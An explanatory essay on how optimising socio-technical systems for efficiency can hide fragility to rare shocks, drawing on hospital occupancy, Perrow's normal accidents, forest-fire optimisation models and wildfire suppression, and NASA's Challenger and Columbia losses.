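# Hidden fragility in socio-technical systems: how optimising for short-term performance raises vulnerability to rare shocks

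## What fragility means and why efficiency can create it

Hidden fragility is a weakness that does not show while a system works normally but makes the damage from a rare shock disproportionately large. Ecologists, engineers, economists and sociologists have studied it, mostly in socio-technical systems such as power grids, banks and hospitals, whose behaviour depends on both machines and the people, firms and rules that run them. Researchers in several of these fields suspect that the weakness is often a by-product of efficiency. People who run such systems have good reasons to cut idle resources, but some of those resources are there for emergencies.

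### A hospital with four empty beds

A 200-bed hospital that runs at 98% occupancy has 4 empty beds on a typical day. At 85% it would have 30, so it would be paying for 26 more unused beds. The saving from higher occupancy appears in the accounts every day, but the drawback appears only when patients arrive faster than they leave. Empty beds are an example of slack, which is spare capacity, stock, time or capital that is idle on ordinary days but absorbs shocks.

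Jones (2024), in *A New Approach for Understanding International Hospital Bed Numbers*, used Erlang B, a queueing formula for services with no waiting room, to estimate how often arriving patients find no free bed. In a pool of 200 beds, this happens to about 0.1% of patients at 83% average occupancy, 1% at 90% and 3% at 93%. Extending the same formula to 98% occupancy gives roughly 18%. Hospitals seldom send emergencies away. They cancel operations, keep people waiting in the emergency department and put medical patients on surgical wards, so the percentages are better read as a measure of pressure than as a count of refusals.

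According to Jones's figures, average occupancy of general and acute beds in England rose from around 86% in 2010/11 to 91.6% in late 2023. In late November, the Health and Social Care Committee asked the government to bring back a national target of 92% (*MPs call for hospital bed occupancy target*, 2026). Within a week, Kirby and Jones (2026) reported in *Thousands fill hospital beds as early flu wave sweeps England* that flu patients were filling an average of 3,834 beds a day, compared with 1,717 in the same week of 2025.

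The Covid pandemic was a harder test, and it showed how robustness differs from resilience. Robustness is the ability to keep working under disturbances of a specified kind and size. Resilience is the ability to adapt and recover after a disturbance, including one that nobody planned for. Judged by bed numbers alone, England's hospitals were not robust to the first wave. *The J-IDEA Pandemic Planner*, a capacity-planning study, started from 99,569 general and acute beds, 90% of them occupied, and estimated that the peak of 15,700 Covid patients would have left the country 5,931 beds short. Yet *Hospital bed capacity and usage across secondary healthcare providers in England* found that hospitals filled all their general beds on only 10 of 11,851 hospital-days that spring. They had opened extra beds and postponed routine work. Beds that could take a ventilator ran out more often, on 226 hospital-days.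 Hospitals made up for much of their lack of spare capacity by adapting, partly by making some patients wait longer for operations.

### Holling's two senses of resilience

In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), the ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished two meanings of resilience. Engineering resilience is how strongly a system resists being pushed away from its usual state and how fast it returns there. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance the system can absorb before it changes into a different kind of system. The engineering sense assumes one stable state, while the ecological sense allows for several, and for changes that are hard to reverse.

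A system can gain in the first sense while it loses in the second. Holling's example is the semi-arid grassland of eastern and southern Africa, which wild herds used to graze in short, intense bursts. Two groups of grasses shared the land: productive ones that drought kills easily, and deep-rooted ones that survive both drought and heavy grazing. The bursts of grazing fell hardest on the productive grasses, which allowed the deep-rooted ones to persist. Ranchers then put cattle on the land at a steady, moderate level. Under steady grazing, the productive grasses crowded out the others and the land yielded more. But the ranchers had unintentionally removed the plants that held soil and water through dry years, and a drought of a kind the old grassland had survived could now turn it into shrubland.

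### Harm that grows faster than the shock

In the strict sense, a system is fragile when harm grows faster than the size of the shock, so one large shock does more damage than many small ones of the same total size. Mathematicians call this relationship between shock size and harm convex.

The hospital again makes a simple case. Count harm as the number of patients without a bed. With four beds free, a surge of *x* extra patients leaves *x* − 4 of them without one, or nobody if *x* is four or less. Ten separate surges of four patients do no harm. A single surge of forty, the same number of people, leaves 36 without a bed. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, express the idea as an inequality. With harm *H* counted as a positive number, it reads

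*H*(*nz*) > *n* × *H*(*z*), for *n* greater than 1,

which means that one shock of size *nz* hurts more than *n* shocks of size *z*. (They count harm as negative, which flips the sign and makes the curve concave.)

Taleb and West (2022), in *Working With Convex Responses*, give a measure that is easy to compute by hand. It compares uneven shocks with even ones that have the same average:

*F* = [*f*(*x* + *λ*) + *f*(*x* − *λ*)] / 2 − *f*(*x*)

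Here *f* is harm, *x* the average shock and *λ* the swing around it. If four extra patients come every day, the hospital copes and harm is zero. If eight come one day and none the next, the average is still four, but harm alternates between four and zero, so *F* is 2. If harm were proportional to the size of the shock, *F* would be zero and a manager could safely plan for the average. With thirty beds free, the same swing would cause no harm, and the surge of forty would leave ten people without a bed instead of 36.

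Convexity alone is a poor warning sign, because almost everything that lasts has it. Taleb and Douady point out that the earth has close to 8,000 tiny earthquakes a day, and that any building harmed by them in proportion to their size would have collapsed long ago. Similarly, a coffee cup survives thousands of small knocks but breaks in one fall. In practice, the risk depends on how steeply harm climbs beyond the bend in the curve and how close that bend lies to ordinary conditions, and cutting slack brings it closer.

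The steepness depends largely on how the parts connect. Parts are tightly coupled when there is so little slack between them that a failure in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. Tight coupling makes cascades possible, in which each failure makes the next more likely. Cascades are one way modest triggers can produce heavy-tailed losses, in which very large events, though rare, are frequent enough to dominate the total. In a power law, the standard example, a loss ten times as large might be only ten times as rare. Losses between £10 million and £100 million would then add as much to the long-run total as losses between £1 million and £10 million, and an observer could learn little about that total from a few quiet decades.

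### Normal accidents

The best-known theory of how tight coupling leads to disaster came from the sociologist Charles Perrow, after investigators asked him for a paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* classifies systems by their interactive complexity and their coupling. A system is interactively complex if failures in separate parts can combine in ways that no designer foresaw and no operator can follow at the time. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it fails everyone can see why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

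At Three Mile Island, four faults coincided. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have dealt with any of the four alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and over half of the core melted. Perrow called such an accident "normal" because it follows from the structure of the system, however rarely it happens. Trying harder will not prevent such accidents, and extra safeguards may not either. Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that safeguards add complexity and so can create new kinds of accident.

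In Perrow's theory, pursuing efficiency can increase both interactive complexity and tight coupling. A chemical plant that saves fuel by piping waste heat from one process into another also lets the two processes disturb each other. Tight coupling allows higher throughput. Perrow's entry contrasts Canadian reactors, reportedly more forgiving but much less efficient, with the American design, which utilities scaled up from a smaller and safer naval reactor to gain economies of scale.

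Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, does not count Chernobyl or Fukushima as normal accidents, because the people in charge had not seriously tried to be safe. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, checked Perrow's theory against accident records and found that it fit them poorly. Perrow places aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet commercial flying is remarkably safe, while mining, which he places among the simpler ones, has always been dangerous. They also quote a footnote in which Perrow concedes that he may have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly by how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

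Leveson and colleagues argue that engineers choose how tightly a system is coupled. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors with limited handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time. This seriously weakens the idea that whole industries are bound to have accidents. The link between efficiency and fragility is less affected, because Leveson and colleagues add that loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, which is partly why engineers do not build everything this way.

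### Why a sensible firm buys too little slack

Even a well-run firm may buy too little slack, because it does not bear the whole loss from a shock. Its owners can lose no more than the firm is worth, and bankruptcy passes any further damage to customers, neighbours, creditors or taxpayers. Economists call a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality.

Suppose a firm is worth £40 million. Each year there is a 1% chance of a shock that would do £300 million of damage, and spare capacity costing £1 million a year would prevent all of it.

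| | The firm | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the shock comes | £40 million | £300 million |
| Expected loss per year, at 1% | £0.4 million | £3 million |
| Yearly cost of the spare capacity | £1 million | £1 million |
| Worth buying? | No | Yes |

The firm knows the odds and has done the sum correctly. It would buy the capacity only if the yearly chance of the shock rose above 2.5%, whereas society would want it from about 0.33%. Competition also discourages the purchase, because a rival that goes without has £1 million more to spend each year and about a 90% chance of getting through a decade unharmed. Getting through unharmed can also persuade managers that the margin was never necessary, as happened with the Space Shuttle.

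Real firms often hold more slack than this calculation implies, because customers pay for reliability and lenders don't want them to go bankrupt. Insurance can also close the gap if the insurer inspects the plant and charges for the risk it finds. Perrow describes how this check failed at a large reinsurance company, which discovered that it earned more from moving premiums between currencies than from judging risks well. It hired traders, cut its property inspectors and took on riskier properties to bring in more premiums. More of these properties burned or exploded, but the trading profits more than covered the claims, and the public was left to live with the fires and explosions. Perrow calls this the socialization of risk. A public hospital has no shareholders but has similar incentives, because it must pay for empty beds, while most of the harm to patients left in corridors falls outside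 its budget.

### A claim that evidence could contradict

The testable claim is that optimising a system raises its average performance but makes its worst outcomes more likely or more severe. To test this in a particular case, we need to know what people changed to make the system more efficient, how it then performed on ordinary days, and how a measure of its worst outcomes changed, such as the loss it exceeds in one year out of a hundred.

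Optimisation can make a system more vulnerable to rare shocks and still be worth it. A network might lose £5 million in each ordinary year and £50 million in one year out of a hundred. Suppose that, after a round of cuts, it loses £3 million in an ordinary year and £150 million in the bad one. The worst annual loss has tripled, but the total over the century has fallen from £545 million to £447 million. If the bad year cost £300 million instead, the total would be £597 million and the cuts would be a mistake. If the bad year would destroy the network for good, a hundred-year total is the wrong measure.

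Some efficiency gains count against the claim because they leave the worst outcomes no worse. For example, a large pool of hospital beds can run fuller than a small one at the same risk of turning patients away, because random highs in one ward offset lows in another. In Jones's simulation of properly resourced hospitals, one with 89 beds averaged 48% occupancy and one with 960 beds averaged 82%. Merging small units therefore saves money without making ordinary surges more dangerous, although an epidemic that reaches every ward at once would cancel the advantage. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim writes that distributed fault-tolerant computing arguably improves both efficiency and robustness, but argues that most new technologies reduce robustness and that designers build in tolerance only for the faults they expect.

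Holling found his own counterexample in warm-blooded animals, which thrive while holding their temperature within a narrow band close to the lethal limit. This tight control comes with a narrower range of survivable body temperatures, which by Holling's figures is about 20 degrees Celsius wide in birds and mammals and about 40 in cold-blooded land animals. But five overlapping mechanisms regulate the temperature, none of them especially efficient, and the animal as a whole can live in places that a lizard cannot. An optimised part may thus become more delicate while the whole system becomes more likely to survive, so anyone testing for fragility has to state which of the two they are measuring.

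Studying disasters alone cannot show whether optimisation makes systems fragile. After almost any accident, an investigator can find a safety margin that someone had trimmed, and Perrow complains in his entry that nobody investigates the plants that had the same faults but no accident. A fair test needs to include cases without accidents, or use a system that a researcher can run thousands of times with and without optimisation. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle built such a system, a simulated forest, in the late 1990s.

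## Forests: fire breaks in a simulation and fire suppression in practice

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, represent a forest as a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each either empty or holding a tree. A single spark lands somewhere on the grid. If it hits a tree, the fire spreads through neighbouring trees until it meets empty cells on every side. The yield is the share of the grid that still holds trees afterwards, averaged over all the places where the spark might land.

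If trees are placed at random, a sparse forest consists of small, separate clumps, so fires stay small and each extra tree adds to the yield. When the grid is about 59% full, the clumps join into one that stretches from side to side. This is a critical point, the level of load or connection at which failures stop dying out and can spread through the whole system. Beyond it, extra trees mostly add to what burns, and the yield falls. Even on a very large grid, a random forest therefore cannot yield much more than 0.59.

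Carlson and Doyle then planned the forest, assuming the planner knows where sparks tend to fall. In their example, most sparks land near one corner, and sparks become several hundred thousand times rarer from one edge of the grid to the opposite one. They started with an empty grid and added trees one at a time, always in the cell that gave the highest expected yield. This produced dense stands separated by lines of empty cells, which act as fire breaks. The stands are smaller where sparks are more common.

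The planned forest yields more than 0.9. It has far more trees than a random forest at the critical point, yet its average fire is much smaller. Its fire breaks are a form of slack, since empty cells produce no timber. They take up less than 10% of the grid, compared with the 41% or so that is empty in a random forest at its highest yield, because they are placed where they are most likely to be useful.

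The planned forest also has weaknesses that the random one lacks. A single tree growing in a fire break lets fire spread to the next stand. If sparks start to fall evenly across the grid, large fires become more common than small ones, because a spark is then more likely to hit a big stand than a small one. Neither change affects the usual range of fire sizes in a random forest. Carlson and Doyle named the planned state highly optimized tolerance (HOT). In *Complexity and robustness* (2002), they describe such systems as "robust yet fragile" and argue that the two qualities are inevitably intertwined.

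### Why the best layout produces a power law

The sizes of the large fires in the planned forest follow a power law, even though the distribution of sparks does not. Manning, Carlson and Doyle explain why in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, using a simpler model that has no grid, only probabilities, losses and resources.

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the next fire starts in region *i*, *r*ᵢ the amount of fire break in that region, and *l*ᵢ the area lost if a fire starts there. More fire break means smaller losses:

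*l*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ^(−*b*)

In a flat forest *b* is 2, because doubling the length of fire break makes each stand half as long and half as wide, with a quarter of the area. The planner distributes a fixed total length of fire break to minimise the expected loss, which is the sum of *p*ᵢ*l*ᵢ over all regions.

At the best allocation, moving a metre of fire break from one region to another cannot help, so the last metre must save the same expected loss everywhere. That saving is the rate at which *p*ᵢ*l*ᵢ falls as *r*ᵢ grows:

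*b* × *p*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ^(−(*b*+1)) = the same constant in every region

It follows that *p*ᵢ is proportional to *r*ᵢ^(*b*+1). Since *r*ᵢ equals *l*ᵢ^(−1/*b*), substituting it gives

*p*ᵢ ∝ *l*ᵢ^(−(1+1/*b*))

which is a power law. Nothing in the argument requires the sparks themselves to have a heavy tail. They do need to favour some places over others. As *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) points out, evenly spread sparks give no heavy tail, because the best layout then has stands of equal size.

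In an example with two regions and *b* = 1, the planner has one unit of fire break to share between them. The next fire starts in region A with probability 0.9 and in region B with probability 0.1. Under the rule above, each region's share is proportional to the square root of its probability. The square roots are in the ratio three to one, so A gets 0.75 and B gets 0.25.

| | Optimised split | Equal split |
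|---|---|---|
| Fire break in A and B | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Loss from a fire in A | 1.33 | 2 |
| Loss from a fire in B | 4 | 2 |
| Expected loss | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Expected loss if the probabilities swap | 3.73 | 2.0 |

Optimising cuts the expected loss by a fifth but doubles the worst loss, even when the planner has the probabilities exactly right. If the probabilities are swapped, the optimised design does almost twice as badly as the equal split. With smaller errors, it still does better than the equal split as long as at least three quarters of fires start in A.

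### A more cautious planner

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, trace the disastrous fires to the planner's choice of goal. A planner who maximises average yield treats one loss of 4 as no worse than two losses of 2, but a forest owner who could be ruined by the larger loss would consider it worse. Newman and colleagues compare the planner to a gambler who always bets to maximise total return and is certain to go broke eventually.

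Suppose the planner in the two-region example instead minimises the expected square of the loss, which gives large fires extra weight. The shares become about 0.68 and 0.32. The expected loss rises only from 1.60 to 1.64, while the worst loss falls from 4 to 3.08. If the probabilities swap, the expected loss is 2.92 instead of 3.73, although an equal split would do better in that case.

Newman and colleagues applied the same idea to a forest of 128 by 128 cells. They gave the planner a utility function, a formula that converts each loss into a measure of how bad it is, and varied the planner's aversion to large losses. They named this approach constrained optimization with limited deviations, or COLD. The mean yield was 0.904 with no aversion, 0.900 with strong aversion and 0.888 with the strongest aversion they tried. In their mathematical version of the model, the strongest aversion restricted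 the power law to about the smallest fifth of the range of fire sizes and eliminated fires that destroy the whole forest.

At least in this model, a planner can avoid most of the worst fires by giving up less than 2% of the yield, which is a serious objection to the idea that efficiency and fragility are inseparable. Newman and colleagues conjectured that cautious designs would also cope better with gaps in fire breaks and with unexpected sparks, because the largest stands in those designs are smaller. They acknowledge that caution could reduce yield more in other models. Carlson and Doyle had suggested a cruder version of the same remedy, which is to stop planting before the forest reaches its peak yield.

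### Heavy tails without a planner

Large disasters can also follow a power law in systems that nobody has optimised. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987), in *Self-Organized Criticality*, simulated something like a pile of sand on a grid, where each cell has a number for the steepness of its slope. When the number passes a threshold, the sand slides, which lowers that cell's number by four and raises the number of each of its four neighbours by one. This can push the neighbours over the threshold too.

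Bak and colleagues let an overly steep pile collapse until it came to rest, then disturbed one cell at a time. Most disturbances moved a few cells, but some moved a large part of the pile, and the sizes of these avalanches followed a power law over about two orders of magnitude. The pile had reached a critical point by itself, whereas a random forest reaches one only if someone sets the density to the right value. Bak and colleagues called this process self-organized criticality and proposed it as a common explanation for power laws in nature. Other researchers have since used it to model blackouts in power grids.

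If a real system works like the sandpile, its largest failures are not evidence that anyone cut its margins too far. A power law is therefore not enough to show whether optimisation is to blame, and Carlson and Doyle consider it the least important of the features they list for HOT. They propose looking at how a system responds to small rearrangements. Moving a few trees has little effect on a random forest at its critical point, but it can drastically change the fires in a planned one.

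Forests turned out to be a poor example of self-organized criticality. In Drossel and Schwabl's standard model, trees grow back at random and lightning occasionally burns a connected clump. Early simulations seemed to show a power law. In *Critical Behaviour of the Drossel-Schwabl Forest Fire Model*, Grassberger ran the model on grids of up to 65,536 cells a side and concluded that the earlier scaling laws were spurious. Pruessner and Jensen also found that simple scaling clearly fails, in *Broken scaling in the Forest Fire Model*. *Self-organization without conservation* (2009) reports that the model's steady state is not critical.

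### Records of real fires

Carlson and Doyle describe their simulation as "at best remotely connected with forest management", but they and several fire scientists compared the theory with historical records in *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance* (Moritz, Morais and colleagues, 2005). They used records of fires from Alaska, the Australian Capital Territory and US wildlife lands, and tree rings from the western United States. They also studied about 800 fires over 85 years in Los Padres National Forest in California, where the largest 15 accounted for half of the area burned.

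The simple HOT model of probabilities, losses and resources predicts that a fire 100 times as large should be about ten times as rare, while the self-organized forest-fire model predicts that it should be only about twice as rare. Moritz and colleagues found that the records closely matched the HOT prediction.

The match is weaker evidence for HOT than it looks, because the theory also allows curves that don't fit the data. In the version that Newman and colleagues solved, a fire 100 times as large is about 1,000 times as rare, which they noted was far from the real data. Manning and colleagues later traced the disagreement between the two models to the density of fire breaks, which are sparse in the simpler model and dense in the one with the steeper curve.

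Moritz and colleagues also ran a detailed simulation of southern California, with realistic terrain, plants and weather but no optimisation. It produced almost the same curve as the Los Padres record. They suggest that natural feedbacks between fire and vegetation may have partly organised the landscape, though they say their results do not prove this. The simulated ecosystem coped with its usual fires but not with a new kind of fuel. When they added a flammable non-native grass, the grass and the fires helped each other spread, until most fires covered nearly the whole landscape.

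### Putting out the mild fires

The US federal government has had a policy of suppressing wildfires since 1910 (Hanson, 2026, *Is Wildfire Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem*). Crews put out most fires while they are small. Foresters have long worried that this lets dead wood and undergrowth build up, making later fires harder to stop. They call this the fire suppression paradox.

In *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) studied a different effect that begins immediately. Fire crews can usually stop mild fires but not severe ones, so the fires that escape them are disproportionately severe. Kreider and colleagues call this the suppression bias. They used a simulation because the bias is difficult to measure in real forests, almost all of which have fire suppression.

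They generated fires with random start dates and weather, then reran each fire under five policies. One policy did nothing, and three others sent crews after four hours, two hours or one hour, with increasingly strong efforts against fires that escaped. All three stopped mild fires more effectively than severe ones. The fifth, which they call progressive suppression, skipped the initial attack and fought more intense burning harder than less intense burning. They repeated the simulations for 25 levels of dryness and again for 25 levels of fuel, with 5 million simulated fires in each set.

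The most aggressive suppression policy more than doubled the average share of a fire's area that burned at high severity, compared with no suppression. Average severity rose by as much as it would in 102 years of climate change under a high-emissions scenario without suppression. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area under the most aggressive policy, compared with 4% without suppression. As the climate dried, the area burned doubled every 14 years under aggressive suppression and every 39 years without it.

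Suppression still reduced the total area burned, and the faster doubling started from a smaller base. Average severity rose largely because suppression removed the milder fires. If nine mild fires and one severe one break out and crews extinguish the nine, the severe share rises from 10% to 100%, although the severe fire is no worse. In the simulation, each fire had the same weather and fuel under every policy, so suppression could only make it smaller.

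The suppression bias alone therefore does not show that preventing small fires makes the worst ones worse. That would require a further effect, such as fuel building up where mild fires would otherwise have burned it. Kreider and colleagues left this out by treating every fire as independent of earlier ones, and they argue that their estimates may be conservative as a result. They did test the effect of extra fuel, and found that the area burned doubled with every 94 years of fuel accumulation under no suppression and every 19 years under the most aggressive policy, again from a smaller base.

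The bias can still harm plants that depend on mild fires, because fewer mild fires reach them and a larger share of the fires that do are intense. People who see only disastrous fires may also become less willing to let any fire burn, which strengthens the policy that removed the mild ones. Kreider and colleagues compare fire suppression to overprescribing antibiotics, which kills the weaker bacteria and leaves the resistant ones.

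Their simulation also left out changes in slope, wind direction and fuel within each fire, and shortages of crews when too many fires burn at once. Even so, it reproduced some broad patterns in US records, in which crews contain 97–99% of fires before they reach 121 hectares and the largest 1% account for 98% of the burned area. A more recent field study bears on the assumption that severe fires defeat fire crews. In *Fire lines adjacent to aspen are unlikely to hold*, Carter, Balch and colleagues (2026) examined fire lines in the southern Rocky Mountains and found that even those beside aspen would probably fail in extreme conditions.

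### Does fuel build-up make later fires worse?

Researchers broadly agree that suppression reduces the total area burned but disagree about whether it leads to worse fires later. The review *Novel wildfire regimes under climate change and human activity* reports that long-term monitoring of the effects is rare and the results are undetermined.

Forests of the same type can respond differently to a lack of fire. *Trends and Gaps in Prescribed Burning Research* describes one study in which unburned ponderosa pine had filled with saplings that could carry flames into the treetops, and another in which pine that had not burned for a long time was open and had no such saplings. Logging or grazing, rather than fire policy, seems to explain the difference. The review also compares two analyses of whether deliberate burning protects houses. The analysis of part of the data found a small benefit,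 but the analysis of all the data found that burning made house losses more likely.

Hanson questions whether fuel build-up explains recent severe fires in California's giant sequoia groves. Land managers blamed the fires on a century of fire suppression, and lawmakers used that explanation to justify a bill allowing logging in the groves. Hanson treats the explanation as a hypothesis that needed testing first. Giant sequoias depend on fire to reproduce effectively, so even a severe fire does not only harm them.

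Some simulations do support letting mild fires burn. *Using Unplanned Fires to Help Suppressing Future Large Fires in Mediterranean Forests* models how one year's fires affect the next year's, which Kreider and colleagues left out. In its simulations, crews could use recently burned land as a barrier to fire. When they fought fewer fires in mild years, they had more opportunities to stop fires in dangerous years.

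Kreider and colleagues' progressive policy reduced the share of a fire burning at high severity by an average of 17% compared with no suppression, and it slowed the doubling of burned area to once every 44 years as the climate dried. But the policy would be hard to adopt, because it means leaving some fires alone near places where people live and accepting frequent light smoke in exchange for less of the heavy smoke from large fires. Adopting it also becomes harder as the climate dries and people build more houses in flammable areas, which leaves fewer days and places where a mild fire is safe.

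US policy has been moving the other way. In July 2025, a House committee passed a bill that would require federal crews to extinguish fires within 24 hours of detection. In April 2026, Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins announced that the government would continue its "full suppression strategy", according to the advocacy group National Forest Advocates. Managers have an understandable reason to prefer early suppression, since the homes a fire threatens today are easier to identify than those that might benefit from less fuel in twenty years.

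If suppression does make later fires worse, it creates fragility in a different way from a HOT design. In Carlson and Doyle's forest, the danger comes from protection in the wrong place, so a planner needs better estimates of where fires will start or a layout that depends less on those estimates. With suppression, fuel can build up even if managers know where fires will start, because they put out the small fires that would have burned it. Levees can create a similar danger by keeping out small floods and encouraging people to build on the land behind them, where a flood large enough to overtop the levee will do more damage.

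## The Space Shuttle: how repeated success hid a shrinking margin

An organisation can use up its safety margin without anyone deciding to. NASA lost the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven people aboard, to faults that its engineers had seen on earlier flights and come to accept. Because the earlier crews had come home safely, the faults looked less dangerous than they were.

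### Rasmussen's model of drift

Between the two accidents, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, proposed a general explanation of how margins disappear. He pictures work as movement within a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation fails financially; beyond the second, the workload is more than people will accept; and beyond the third, the work is unsafe. Managers push work away from the first boundary by demanding efficiency, and staff move it away from the second by finding easier ways to do the job. Both movements tend to bring the work closer to the third. People also vary their methods from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, so they have many chances to discover cheaper and easier methods that lie nearer the safety boundary.

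Workers seldom know how near they are to the safety boundary. A hazardous plant has several layers of defence, so a breach in one layer usually has no visible effect. Where the boundary lies for one worker also depends on what other people have done to the remaining layers. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, different parts of the business had made decisions about passenger numbers, truck loads, schedules and docking. Each was trying to save time or money, and nobody could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen argues that preventing the final error in such a case would probably only postpone the accident until some other small variation set it off.

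Rasmussen's model is hard to test. He supports it mainly with accident inquiries, which leave out organisations that drifted and then corrected themselves. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift, but the simulation is based on Rasmussen's account, so it shows that the account is coherent, not that organisations behave this way. The Shuttle is a better test than most cases because NASA wrote down its reasons for flying before every launch.

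### Challenger and the O-rings

The Shuttle's two solid rocket boosters were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. Hot gas was never supposed to damage the rings, but on some flights it did. After the first incident, engineers concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which compared the Challenger and Columbia accidents, considers this conclusion the turning point. From then on, engineers expected erosion, and they treated each flight that survived it as evidence in favour of flying the next. The board describes the engineers' body of experience as "an elastic waistband" that stretched to fit larger and larger deviations.

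The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance. It differs from ordinary rule-breaking because the people involved follow the official procedure, through which they gradually approve things the original design ruled out.

In January 1985, a Shuttle stood on the launch pad through three unusually cold nights. After the flight, engineers found that gas had eroded the first O-ring in a joint and reached the second. They saw that they needed to test how cold affected the seals, but the tests had low priority because the second ring was undamaged and such weather seemed unlikely to recur. On the eve of Challenger's launch a year later, with cold weather again a concern, they still had no test data. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off. The presidential commission on the accident found that NASA had asked the contractor to prove that launching was unsafe,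 when it should have required proof that it was safe.

The physicist Richard Feynman rejected one of the arguments for flying in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. Gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because an experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. Feynman argued that a bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, because the beam was not supposed to crack. Officials also relied on a formula to predict erosion, but some of the measurements behind it were twice the predicted value, and nobody understood why erosion varied so much between flights.

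Feynman found the same loosening of standards in the main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. Engineers had originally required two sample engines to run for twice the approved time without failing. When turbine blades began to crack, they set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which they had first found a crack, which left no margin. Others argued that a cracked blade did not count as a failure unless it broke completely. By that definition no engine had failed, and cracks were treated as a maintenance issue.

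Feynman compared relying on past flights to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the second. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that a person playing roulette knows that death is possible, whereas NASA's staff believed that each launch was safe. Feynman's point that past success is weak evidence of safety still holds, but the objection affects the remedy. Replacing reckless managers would help if they had knowingly gambled, but careful successors using the same procedures could make the same mistake.

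### One in 100 or one in 100,000

NASA's managers thought the Shuttle was far safer than its engineers did. According to Feynman, managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, which would let NASA launch one every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The working engineers' estimates were closer to 1 in 100. Engineers also disagreed with one another about the chance of main engine failure alone, which the manufacturer's engineers put at 1 in 10,000 and NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300.

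Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials dismissed the comparison because those rockets had carried no crew, and wrote that for a crewed vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". The Shuttle's own 24 safe flights were too few to settle the dispute, since a vehicle with a 1 in 100 risk of failure on each flight would have an almost 80% chance of completing 24 flights safely.

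| Source of the figure | Chance of losing a Shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers before Challenger | About 1 in 100 |
| Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, 1989 | 1 in 100 to 3 in 100 |
| Record up to the loss of Columbia | 2 in 113, or about 1 in 57 |

If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 113 flights would have been less than one in a million. With a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, it would have been about 31%.

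### Columbia and the foam

Insulating foam covered the Shuttle's external fuel tank. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the design required the tank to shed no debris, and the heat shield only had to withstand trivial impacts. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many heat-shield tiles that NASA replaced more than 300. NASA already routinely repaired tiles between flights, so foam damage came to look like ordinary maintenance.

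The closest call came in 1988, when debris from a booster hit Atlantis. It came back with 707 marks and one tile missing. By luck, the missing tile had covered a thick aluminium plate over an antenna. The commander of Atlantis later told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that hot gas might have burned through without the plate.

The largest pieces of foam tended to come from a ramp near the struts that joined the tank to the Shuttle. In October 2002, a chunk from this ramp hit one of Atlantis's boosters. NASA had classed every previous ramp loss it noticed as an anomaly that engineers had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. This time, managers asked only for a study, and let its deadline slip until after two more missions, the second of which was Columbia's.

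At the review before the first of the two missions, managers saw a slide stating that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights and, wrongly, that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office estimated that the ramp had a 99% chance of keeping its foam. The board went through the old photographs and found that the ramp had lost foam on 7 of the 72 flights with good enough images, including two losses that NASA had missed. The true loss rate was therefore about 10%, not 1%.

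On 16 January 2003, foam from the ramp struck Columbia's left wing shortly after launch. In 1988, mission control had told the crew of Atlantis to inspect their Shuttle with a camera on its robotic arm. Columbia was flying without an arm, and managers declined to request images of it in orbit. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and the Shuttle broke up.

### Less money and a fixed date

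The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced the accident partly to a decade of cost-cutting. The Shuttle budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power, and the workforce fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. The Shuttle's past success helped to justify the cuts. In 1995, an advisory committee called it "a mature and reliable system" and recommended much less NASA oversight. NASA's own safety panel replied that this "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". José Garcia, a senior engineer, wrote to President Clinton to defend having a government team and a contractor's team check each other's work. Garcia conceded that this was expensive but said that it prevented catastrophic errors.

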